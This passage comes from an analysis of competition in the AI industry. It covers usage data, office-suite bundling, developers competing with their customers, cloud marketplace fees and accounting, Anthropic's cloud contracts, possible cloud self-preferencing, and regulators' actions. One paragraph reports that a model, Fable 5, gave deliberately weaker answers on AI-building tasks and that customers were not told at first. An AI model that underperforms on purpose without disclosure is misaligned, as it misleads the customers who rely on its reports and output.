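Evans allowed that his conclusion could change if a model kept learning from its users after release, or if there were private data that improved with scale. There is some evidence that usage data help. Cursor reported in September 2025 that after it retrained its code-completion model on users' reactions, the model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

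These data usually belong to whoever owns the finished product. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, measures how many of its suggestions lawyers accept. The developer that supplies Spellbook's models doesn't automatically see whether a lawyer kept a clause, and contracts with business customers usually bar developers from training on the customers' text. A developer that sells its own tool can see more of how people use it. But Cursor got its improvement with a tiny fraction of Google's users, so a large cloud firm should have no trouble collecting enough data.

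Habit and reputation also make a model harder to replace. In Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, a Spellbook engineer says many features ended up "in the Anthropic bucket" because Anthropic had been substantially ahead many times in three years. This habit helps Anthropic between releases, but it came from having better models and would probably fade without them.

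Even a large collection of add-ons from other companies probably won't produce the network effect that Evans found missing, judging by legal software. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released more than 20 connectors to the software law firms use, along with 12 plugins for particular kinds of legal work (LawSites, 2026). OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September with 26 plugins from legal software companies (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*). Microsoft's October launch was the fourth by an AI giant in five months, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026). Software companies want their products to work with every popular assistant, so the add-ons aren't exclusive to any one of them.

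The last possible advantage is AI that speeds up its maker's own research. Mowshowitz reads this, under the name "closing the loop", as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. Suppose one developer is three months of ordinary research ahead of another. If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies, the follower can cover that distance in six weeks, so the lead shrinks. But suppose the leader's better model doubles its speed while the follower's model raises its speed by only 50%. In six months, the leader does 12 months' worth of ordinary research and the follower does nine. The gap doubles to six months' worth, which would take the follower four months to cover.

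The gain therefore has to be larger for the leader, but selling the model reduces that advantage because rivals can use it for their own research. Anthropic has tried to limit such use. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave weaker answers on tasks related to building AI. Anthropic did not tell customers at first, but agreed to notify them after complaints. OpenAI's models have already helped make its services cheaper to run, but evidence of a widening gap is harder to find. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead over the other leading firms has typically shrunk by 60 per cent in a year.

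### Microsoft and Google already own the office

Microsoft and Google can put an assistant inside the word processor, spreadsheet and email program that a company already pays for. The company doesn't have to find a new supplier, and its files are already there.

Google has made its Gemini assistant cheap by bundling it with its Workspace office software. Until January 2025, a business on the standard Workspace plan paid $12 per person per month and could add Gemini for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14. Customers now pay for Gemini whether or not they use it, so a rival assistant at $20 has to be worth $20 a month more than Gemini. For an employee who costs $50 an hour, that is 24 minutes of work. Bundling is therefore a serious problem for an assistant about as good as Gemini, but one that saves each employee an hour a month more than Gemini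 does is still worth buying.

Workplace chat is a worrying precedent. Microsoft added Teams to its office subscriptions in 2017. By July 2019, Teams had 13 million daily users, while Slack, which launched earlier, had about 10 million. Slack survived, but as part of Salesforce, which agreed to buy it in 2020.

Microsoft has had a slower start with AI. In January 2026 it told investors it had sold 15 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, which usually costs $30 a month. That was about 3 per cent of its 450 million business subscribers, more than two years after launch, although the number of seats had more than doubled in a year. The next month, Google said it had sold over 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for businesses, in about four months. Both numbers have probably grown since. A large firm can therefore sell millions of assistants quickly,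 but most office customers will not pay an extra $30 a month just because the assistant is built into Word.

When an office suite includes an assistant at no extra cost, the number of people who have it is a poor guide to how many use it. It is more useful to look at how many companies also pay for a separate AI service. In October 2026, over 40 per cent of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI and a similar share paid Anthropic, although nearly all of them must already have had an office suite.

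Independent tools can also work inside the suite. Spellbook runs as an add-in to Word, and its chief executive says much of its engineering work goes into handling Word's formatting rules, which fill more than 5,000 pages. According to Spellbook, Anthropic's own assistant now edits Word documents with tracked changes. Microsoft's Copilot for Legal also reviews and drafts contracts in Word, so all three products compete inside a program that Microsoft controls.

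### Competing with customers

A model developer that sells applications takes business from companies that buy its tokens. The conflict is sharpest when the developer sells its tool at a flat price those companies can't match.

In the running example, a million tokens cost $2 to serve and sell for $6. Suppose a programmer uses 50 million tokens a month. The model's developer can serve them for $100, while an independent toolmaker must pay the developer $300. If the developer sells its own coding agent for $200 a month, it makes $100, but a toolmaker that matches the price loses $100.

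The developer also gives up the $200 it would have made by selling those tokens to the toolmaker, which is twice what it makes from its own subscriber. Its own tool is still the better choice if the toolmaker is more likely than not to move the programmer to a different model. Unlike Claude Code's users, who are normally limited to its developer's models, Cursor's users can choose a competitor's model from a menu.

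Cursor responded by making a cheaper model, Composer 2, which it released in March 2026 and built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the use of Kimi only after launch, when users found references to it. About a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* calls such a model a strategic necessity for a company that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on them.

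Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. A company's own test is weak evidence, but an independent index of coding agents ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor trained its model further on code and then on simulated jobs in Cursor's harness. Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, so a job with 400,000 input and 100,000 output tokens costs 45 cents. The same job cost $4.50 with Opus 4.6 in the spring, but by September it cost $1.80 with Sonnet 5 or GPT-6 Sol, so Cursor's price advantage was much smaller.

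Cursor still needed more computing power than it could afford alone. When SpaceX bought it in August 2026, Cursor (2026) said the deal would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue in the seven weeks to 30 September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). It had survived competition from Claude Code. But Cursor, one of Anthropic's largest customers, now belonged to the maker of a competing model and was training a much larger model from scratch with its new owner.

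Developers can also refuse to sell to competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, which could cover almost any coding tool. The passages Brookings quotes from Google's and OpenAI's terms forbid only competing models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later cut off OpenAI.

OpenAI's treatment of Cursor shows the limits of threatening to withhold a model. Two weeks after the SpaceX deal, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites distrust and accuses Elon Musk's companies of having broken earlier contracts. The deadline passed without a cutoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the two companies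 announced a new agreement on 2 December. It kept OpenAI's models in the editor, now called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX uses their output. OpenAI presumably also wanted the sales, since a cutoff would have sent some of the editor's users to Claude or Grok.

Anthropic lost a partner when it moved into design software. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, reports that Anthropic asked Figma and Canva to be partners for Claude Design, then added so many features just before launch that it competed with them directly. Figma pulled out, and its chief executive said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". Anthropic's product chief left Figma's board.

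When Anthropic released legal tools in February 2026, shares in RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, fell by 14 per cent in a day. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that weekly demonstrations for lawyers at Spellbook, a much smaller and apparently more vulnerable company, rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the news. Anthropic says that Spellbook still runs mostly on Claude and that its engineers use Claude Code. Anthropic's account comes from a customer story, which is advertising, and the extra demonstrations may not have led to sales. Even so, a new competitor can enlarge a young market by more than it takes from existing companies.

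Application makers can leave a model developer over price even when it doesn't compete with them. Quartz (2026) reported that Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek's open-weight models and expected to save millions of dollars. It is often hard to tell whether price or competition matters more, because a founder who leaves to save money may also be glad to stop paying a rival.

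### What trust is worth

A developer without a cloud can try to compete on trustworthiness instead of distribution. Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements, just as OpenAI was starting to test them in ChatGPT. This matters to people choosing a free chatbot but hardly to businesses, because OpenAI kept advertisements out of its business plans and they don't appear in an API.

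A developer's conduct can bring in users quickly. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out publicly with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States jumped by 295 per cent and downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent, according to Legal Geek's *AI game plans*. The figures reflect how people felt that week, and many of those who switched may have gone back. The dispute also put a large government customer at risk, so a reputation for principle can also lose a developer sales.

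Companies care more about what happens to their text. Under zero data retention, the provider deletes a request and its answer as soon as the request is finished, so there is nothing left to leak or hand over to a court. But providers have a reason to keep records to investigate misuse, especially for more capable models. Fable 5 came without the zero-retention option, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A hospital or law firm that requires immediate deletion can't use the model.

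Spellbook guarantees zero data retention throughout its product. Its engineers consider Fable the best model for finding problems in contracts, but they describe using versions of Opus and Sonnet for customers' reviews. The company uses Fable to plan its own software and as the standard for testing other models. Fable's price may explain this choice just as well as the retention rule does.

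## What if the cloud firm is supplier, reseller, investor and rival at once?

A company can buy Claude from Anthropic, or order it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and pay on its cloud bill. The same three firms rent machines to Anthropic, own some of its shares and sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic told investors that these firms "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

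### Who gets what from a marketplace sale

An insurer that wants Claude on Amazon's cloud picks it from Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of models, and accepts Anthropic's terms. Anthropic sets the price. The insurer's software sends prompts to Amazon's network, and machines in Amazon's data centres run the model. Amazon counts the tokens, adds the charge to the insurer's monthly bill and passes the payment to Anthropic after taking a fee. Other clouds divide the work differently. When Microsoft began offering Claude in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model itself and Microsoft handled access and billing.

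In the running example, a million tokens sell for $6 and cost $2 in machine time. The table adds a fee of 16 cents on the dollar, the average Anthropic paid in 2025.

| Per million tokens | Direct sale | Sale through a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Marketplace fee | none | $0.96 |
| Rent for machines | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Left for the developer | $4.00 | $3.04 |

The developer keeps 24 per cent less on a marketplace sale, so the fee is worth paying if at least 24 per cent of those sales would not have happened without the marketplace.

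Many buyers have a strong reason to prefer the marketplace. Large companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud firm over several years in return for a discount, and they owe the difference if they spend less. A company that has promised $10 million this year but is on course to use $9 million would still pay $10 million in total if it bought $1 million of Claude through the marketplace, but $11 million if it bought the same tokens directly. Anthropic would have to give its tokens away to match the marketplace, even though it sets the price in both places.

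Some cloud contracts limit how much of a customer's minimum spend can come from other firms' products. A company that will reach its minimum anyway saves no money by buying through the cloud firm, but it still avoids a new contract and another security review. The cloud firm's own models also count towards the minimum, so the spending commitment favours everything in the catalogue and gives Claude no advantage over Amazon's models.

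### Anthropic's sales through the clouds

EconoTimes gives the yearly shares of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud marketplaces, and a second EconoTimes report, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), gives the share for the first half of 2026. The dollar amounts below combine those shares with the revenue figures in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

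| Period | Revenue | Share through marketplaces | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | $5m |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | $124m |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | 47% | $2.2bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | 48% | $7.8bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | about 40% | $6.8bn |

Anthropic did not publish the last share, which is calculated from the 44 per cent it reported for the first nine months of 2026 and could be off by a point or two because of rounding. Marketplace sales were still growing quickly in dollars, but direct sales were growing faster. OpenAI's arrival on Amazon's platform that spring may have taken some marketplace business from Claude, and programmers subscribing directly to Claude Code may have increased direct sales. The published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these effects.

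Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of marketplace sales in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary by 龙. If the rate stayed the same, the fees for the first nine months of 2026 were about $2.3 billion.

The cloud firms also collect payments on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the cloud firms were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of it, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), another Chinese report on the Reuters story. Anthropic's contracts are with the customers themselves, but it warned that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow.

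It also warned that the cloud firms can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote Claude. Seeing its prices could also give them a large advantage in a negotiation. If Anthropic privately offers the insurer a 25 per cent discount, from $6 to $4.50, a cloud salesman who knows this can offer the cloud's own model at $4.40. Without that information, the salesman might set the price too high and lose the sale, or set it lower than necessary and give up revenue.

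### Gross or net

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything a marketplace customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud firm's fee as a selling cost. Under this method, called gross accounting, if a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of costs. Under net accounting, it would report $84 of revenue and no fee, and its profit would be the same.

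American accounting rules require a firm that controls the service before the customer receives it to report the gross amount, as the principal. A firm that only arranges a sale for somebody else is an agent and must report its commission instead. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service.

OpenAI told its investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June report that 金融界 cites. The amount is about right as an annual rate for mid-2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, and if 48 per cent of that came through clouds that kept 16 cents on the dollar, the fees were running at $3.6 billion a year. That is only about 8 per cent of revenue, roughly the same share as in 2025, when net accounting would have reduced revenue from $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion.

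The two companies also had different kinds of deal. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own licence and passed OpenAI a share of the proceeds, so OpenAI had a better case for counting only its share as revenue. A fair comparison still needs to count both companies' revenue the same way, but the accounting difference is too small to explain Anthropic's growth.

Marketplace fees make more difference to gross margin. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves a margin of 85 per cent. Counting the fees as a cost of each sale reduces the margin to about 78 per cent.

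### What Anthropic owes, and what the clouds own

Anthropic has promised each of the three clouds a minimum amount of business. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the sums from the version of the prospectus filed on 2 November. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the average yearly payments with the recipients' revenue.

| Cloud | Minimum purchases | Last year of the contract | Average per year | Share of the supplier's revenue |
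|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | 2033 | $16.5bn | 4.1% |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | 2036 | $11.0bn | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | 2033 | $6.7bn | 2.1% |

The three payments average about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Each is less than a twentieth of the supplier's revenue. A serious dispute with Google would therefore be an emergency for Anthropic, while Google would have only a weak quarter in one part of its business.

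The sums have risen quickly. Dina, citing a September draft, gave $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 on further computing on Google's own chips, which the current minimum for Google excludes.

Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel blocks of capacity that don't arrive. OpenAI has made comparable commitments, though most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the amount OpenAI owes Microsoft at $250 billion.

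Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, which is also their customer. Before its listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would hold 14.7 per cent of its shares and Google 13.7 per cent, but gave no figure for Microsoft. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, and at the end of September it valued its holding at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years.

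These shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its nonvoting stock as "primarily strategic business partners", and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) adds that the agreements cap Amazon's holding at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent. Each investor can waive its cap, which may be why Amazon's projected holding is above 12 per cent.

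The cloud firms' financing gives them more influence. Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but it can delay the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The commitment would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares at the listing. Amazon agreed to provide another $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the targets blacked out in the published contracts. Anthropic says it has beaten Google's targets so far. Because of those targets, Google's money is easiest to get when sales are good and Anthropic could probably raise it elsewhere.

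Amazon had another form of security in October. It held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they came due, it could choose to deduct the money from payments it owed Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts, whereas most lenders have to wait for the borrower to pay.

### How OpenAI got onto Amazon's platform

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, an arrangement that lasted for years. Microsoft later became the only large cloud firm selling OpenAI's main models, which gave it a product that Amazon and Google couldn't offer. OpenAI got money and computing power, but it lost business from companies that wanted to stay on Amazon's cloud.

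The two companies loosened this arrangement in steps. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing and kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too. It received about 27 per cent of OpenAI's reorganised business and the promise of $250 billion in cloud purchases, and it kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. A week later OpenAI agreed to rent $38 billion of computing from Amazon. It could now train and run models on Amazon's machines but still couldn't sell its API in Amazon's catalogue.

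In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI raised its planned purchases from Amazon by $100 billion. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts for Amazon across OpenAI and Anthropic, including $110 billion from Anthropic. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud firm to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managed agents. Microsoft reportedly considered suing because it believed selling Frontier through Amazon might break its exclusive contract with OpenAI.

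In April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement to let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, though new ones normally reach Microsoft's first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models. The day after the amendment, Amazon announced that OpenAI's models and its Codex agent were coming to Bedrock, at first for a limited group of customers. By June, the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google between them sold both Claude and GPT models, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

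OpenAI paid a good deal to end Microsoft's exclusive right, and Microsoft still profits from OpenAI's sales in several ways. But the right had also become less valuable to Microsoft. Whenever a customer stayed on Amazon's cloud and chose Claude, OpenAI lost a sale, and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI. Microsoft had also started selling Claude itself.

### Why a cloud stocks its rivals

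All three cloud firms now sell models that compete with their own products or investments. Amazon sells GPT and Claude alongside its Nova models, Google sells Claude alongside Gemini, and Microsoft sells Claude alongside GPT and its own MAI models.

In the running example, suppose the machine time that the developer rents for $2 costs the cloud firm $1.40. When a customer buys the developer's model through the marketplace, the cloud firm makes 60 cents on the machine time and 96 cents in fees, or $1.56 per million tokens. If the customer buys the cloud firm's own model at the same price, the firm makes $4.60 before training costs.

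That gives the cloud a reason to drop the developer's model only if more than 34 per cent of its customers would accept the cloud's own model instead. Some customers would buy the developer's model directly or from another cloud, and the first cloud would then make nothing on them. If the cloud has to cut its price to $4 to persuade customers to switch, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

A stake in the developer raises these thresholds only slightly. Each time a customer accepts the substitute, the developer misses out on $3.04. A cloud firm with 14.7 per cent of the shares bears about 45 cents of that loss, and other shareholders bear the rest. At the $6 price, the threshold therefore rises from 34 per cent to at most 38 per cent.

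The calculation leaves out the rest of the cloud's business. A company that goes to Google for a model may later move its databases there too, so a cloud with an incomplete catalogue could lose more than model sales. The calculation also leaves out customers' reluctance to switch, which works in the cloud's favour. The most important number is the share of customers who would accept the cloud's own model as a substitute. Few will accept it if it is clearly worse, which gives the cloud a strong reason to stock the better one. If buyers can't tell the models apart, nearly all of them will accept the substitute, and the cloud can drop the developer without losing much. The arrangement therefore protects a developer least when its model has become a commodity.

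### Reach against rent

Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its cloud partnerships are an advantage because the clouds' sales networks let it reach existing cloud customers on a scale that no single organisation could easily match. A cloud firm that keeps a model for its own platform doesn't get this reach. Google could list Gemini in Amazon's catalogue, but Google wants Gemini to attract customers to its own cloud, and Amazon would be promoting a rival's data-centre business.

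That reach can be worth a lot. Suppose three clouds have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a market that buys 500 million units a year, and customers buy models only through their own cloud. If the largest cloud sells its own model to half of its customers, it sells 100 million units and earns $460 million at $4.60 each. An independent developer that wins half of the customers on every cloud sells 250 million units and earns $760 million, at $3.04 each after fees and rent. The developer would need only about 30 per cent of the market to match the largest cloud's earnings.

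Real customers can buy from another cloud, so the example exaggerates the advantage. Still, Anthropic's record supports the argument. It sold $14.6 billion through marketplaces in nine months, and it could hardly have built a comparable sales force in that time. But many of those customers would have come to Anthropic anyway, so not all of the $14.6 billion was extra business.

The clouds also seem secure in the example. The largest cloud makes another $156 million in fees and rent from customers who choose the independent model, and the other two earn similar amounts per unit without owning a good model. If another developer's model becomes more popular next year, the clouds can earn fees and rent from that one instead.

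Most of what Anthropic pays its suppliers and resellers is for computing. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. If marketplace fees were still 16 per cent, they took about another 6 cents, so suppliers and resellers together received roughly 65 cents. The three large clouds got only part of this, because SpaceX and others also supply Anthropic, and they had to pay for buildings, chips and electricity out of their share. They also bore less risk, because Anthropic owes them minimum payments whether or not its next model is popular.

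The two views are compatible, because selling through the clouds can make Anthropic much larger than it would otherwise be, even if the clouds take a share of everything it sells. A third supplier, or a strong direct business, keeps that share down. About 60 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from direct sales in the third quarter, so it would be badly hurt if one cloud dropped Claude, but it would survive. A small developer that sells through only one cloud might not survive being dropped.

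### How a cloud could favour its own model

A cloud firm can hurt a competitor without removing it from the catalogue or raising the fee. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes three ways to do it.

A supplier can give some customers worse service without changing its price list. Suppose a cloud firm can handle 100 requests a second and receives 60 for its own model and 60 for a rival's. If it treats them equally, it serves 50 of each. If it puts its own first, it serves all 60 of them and only 40 of the rival's, so a third of the rival's requests wait or fail. The supplier can also hold back features, for instance by limiting outsiders to shorter documents or giving them new tools later. And it can steer demand by having an agent call its own services by default.

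Besanson and Celani argue that a dominant firm may prefer to keep its rivals alive but weak, because weak rivals still make its platform more useful and compete less with its own products. Customers would see a model run a bit slowly on one cloud, which could have many innocent causes. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some capacity it rents from other firms would arrive late. An outsider can't easily tell an ordinary delay from a decision to serve somebody else first.

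The essay proposes an audit to separate them. Investigators would send similar requests for the firm's own product and an outsider's, in the same region, under the same load and on the same service plan. They would compare the slowest 5 per cent and 1 per cent of responses, errors and refused requests. A gap of more than 15 per cent that lasted for a week without a documented reason would need explaining. If the cloud firm's own assistant answered its slowest requests in 4 seconds and a competitor's took 4.8, the 20 per cent gap would exceed that threshold. The investigators would have to allow for real efficiencies, such as having the product and the model in the same building.

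Firms that control an essential service would then have to give similar outside customers the same quality of service as their own products, keep records of how their software chooses between tools, and offer similar buyers fair and equal terms, with quick settlement of disputes. Regular audits would enforce these duties, with fines tied to revenue from inference.

Besanson and Celani were mainly concerned with firms that sell access to models and also make applications. The duties could therefore apply to Anthropic's treatment of Cursor as well as to Amazon's treatment of Anthropic. The duties would apply only where customers can't switch without substantial cost or loss of quality, where the supplier competes with its customers, and where it can discriminate without changing the price. Many buyers wouldn't meet the first condition. Replit, for example, moved most of its AI spending from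 Anthropic to OpenAI within days. A developer that needs gigawatts of computing capacity would find it much harder to switch.

The essay reports no measurements, so it explains how favouritism could happen but does not show that any cloud firm practises it. The 15 per cent threshold is only an illustration, and it would miss some of the simplest methods, such as paying salesmen a higher commission on the cloud firm's own model.

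### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff, who had obtained the contracts through legal orders, found that the cloud firms had received shares in the AI developers, rights to revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude other suppliers. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Some cloud firms could also see the developers' confidential technical and financial information. The staff were concerned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other firms to get computing power and skilled workers.

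The report contained no accusations of lawbreaking and set no rules. Two of the five commissioners objected to part of it, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman a few days later. The FTC has continued a separate, broader investigation of Microsoft that covers its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses.

American law would make general duties of equal treatment hard to impose. In the *Trinko* case of 2004, the Supreme Court was reluctant to force even a monopolist to share its network with competitors. Separating the cloud firms from the AI developers could also hurt the developers. In November 2024, in the case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that this would damage its business and help larger rivals, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

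Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnerships as possible mergers and let them stand. In 2024 it decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic met the conditions for a full merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had substantial influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

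The CMA was more critical of the cloud market itself. Its inquiry concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on basic cloud services, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. It blamed technical obstacles, charges for moving data out and Microsoft's practice of making some of its software more expensive to run on other clouds. The inquiry group recommended investigating whether both firms have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for them.

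In March 2026 the CMA chose a narrower course. It accepted voluntary changes from Amazon and Microsoft on data charges and compatibility, and said it would begin a strategic market status investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. These investigations normally take up to nine months, so this one should finish in early 2027.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a cloud customer leave with at most two months' notice and normally requires the provider to complete the move within another 30 days. Providers can charge customers what the move costs them until 12 January 2027, when the Act bans switching charges. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year.

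For model access alone, the ban on switching charges will save very little. A trillion tokens of text take up roughly 4 terabytes, which cost about $360 to move out of a cloud at a common list price of 9 cents per gigabyte. The tokens would cost $6 million at $6 per million. The ban matters more to a company that wants to keep its model close to its data and has a petabyte of stored records, which might cost $50,000 or more to move. The Data Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a company that has committed to spend $10 million with a cloud firm can leave within months and still owe much of the money.
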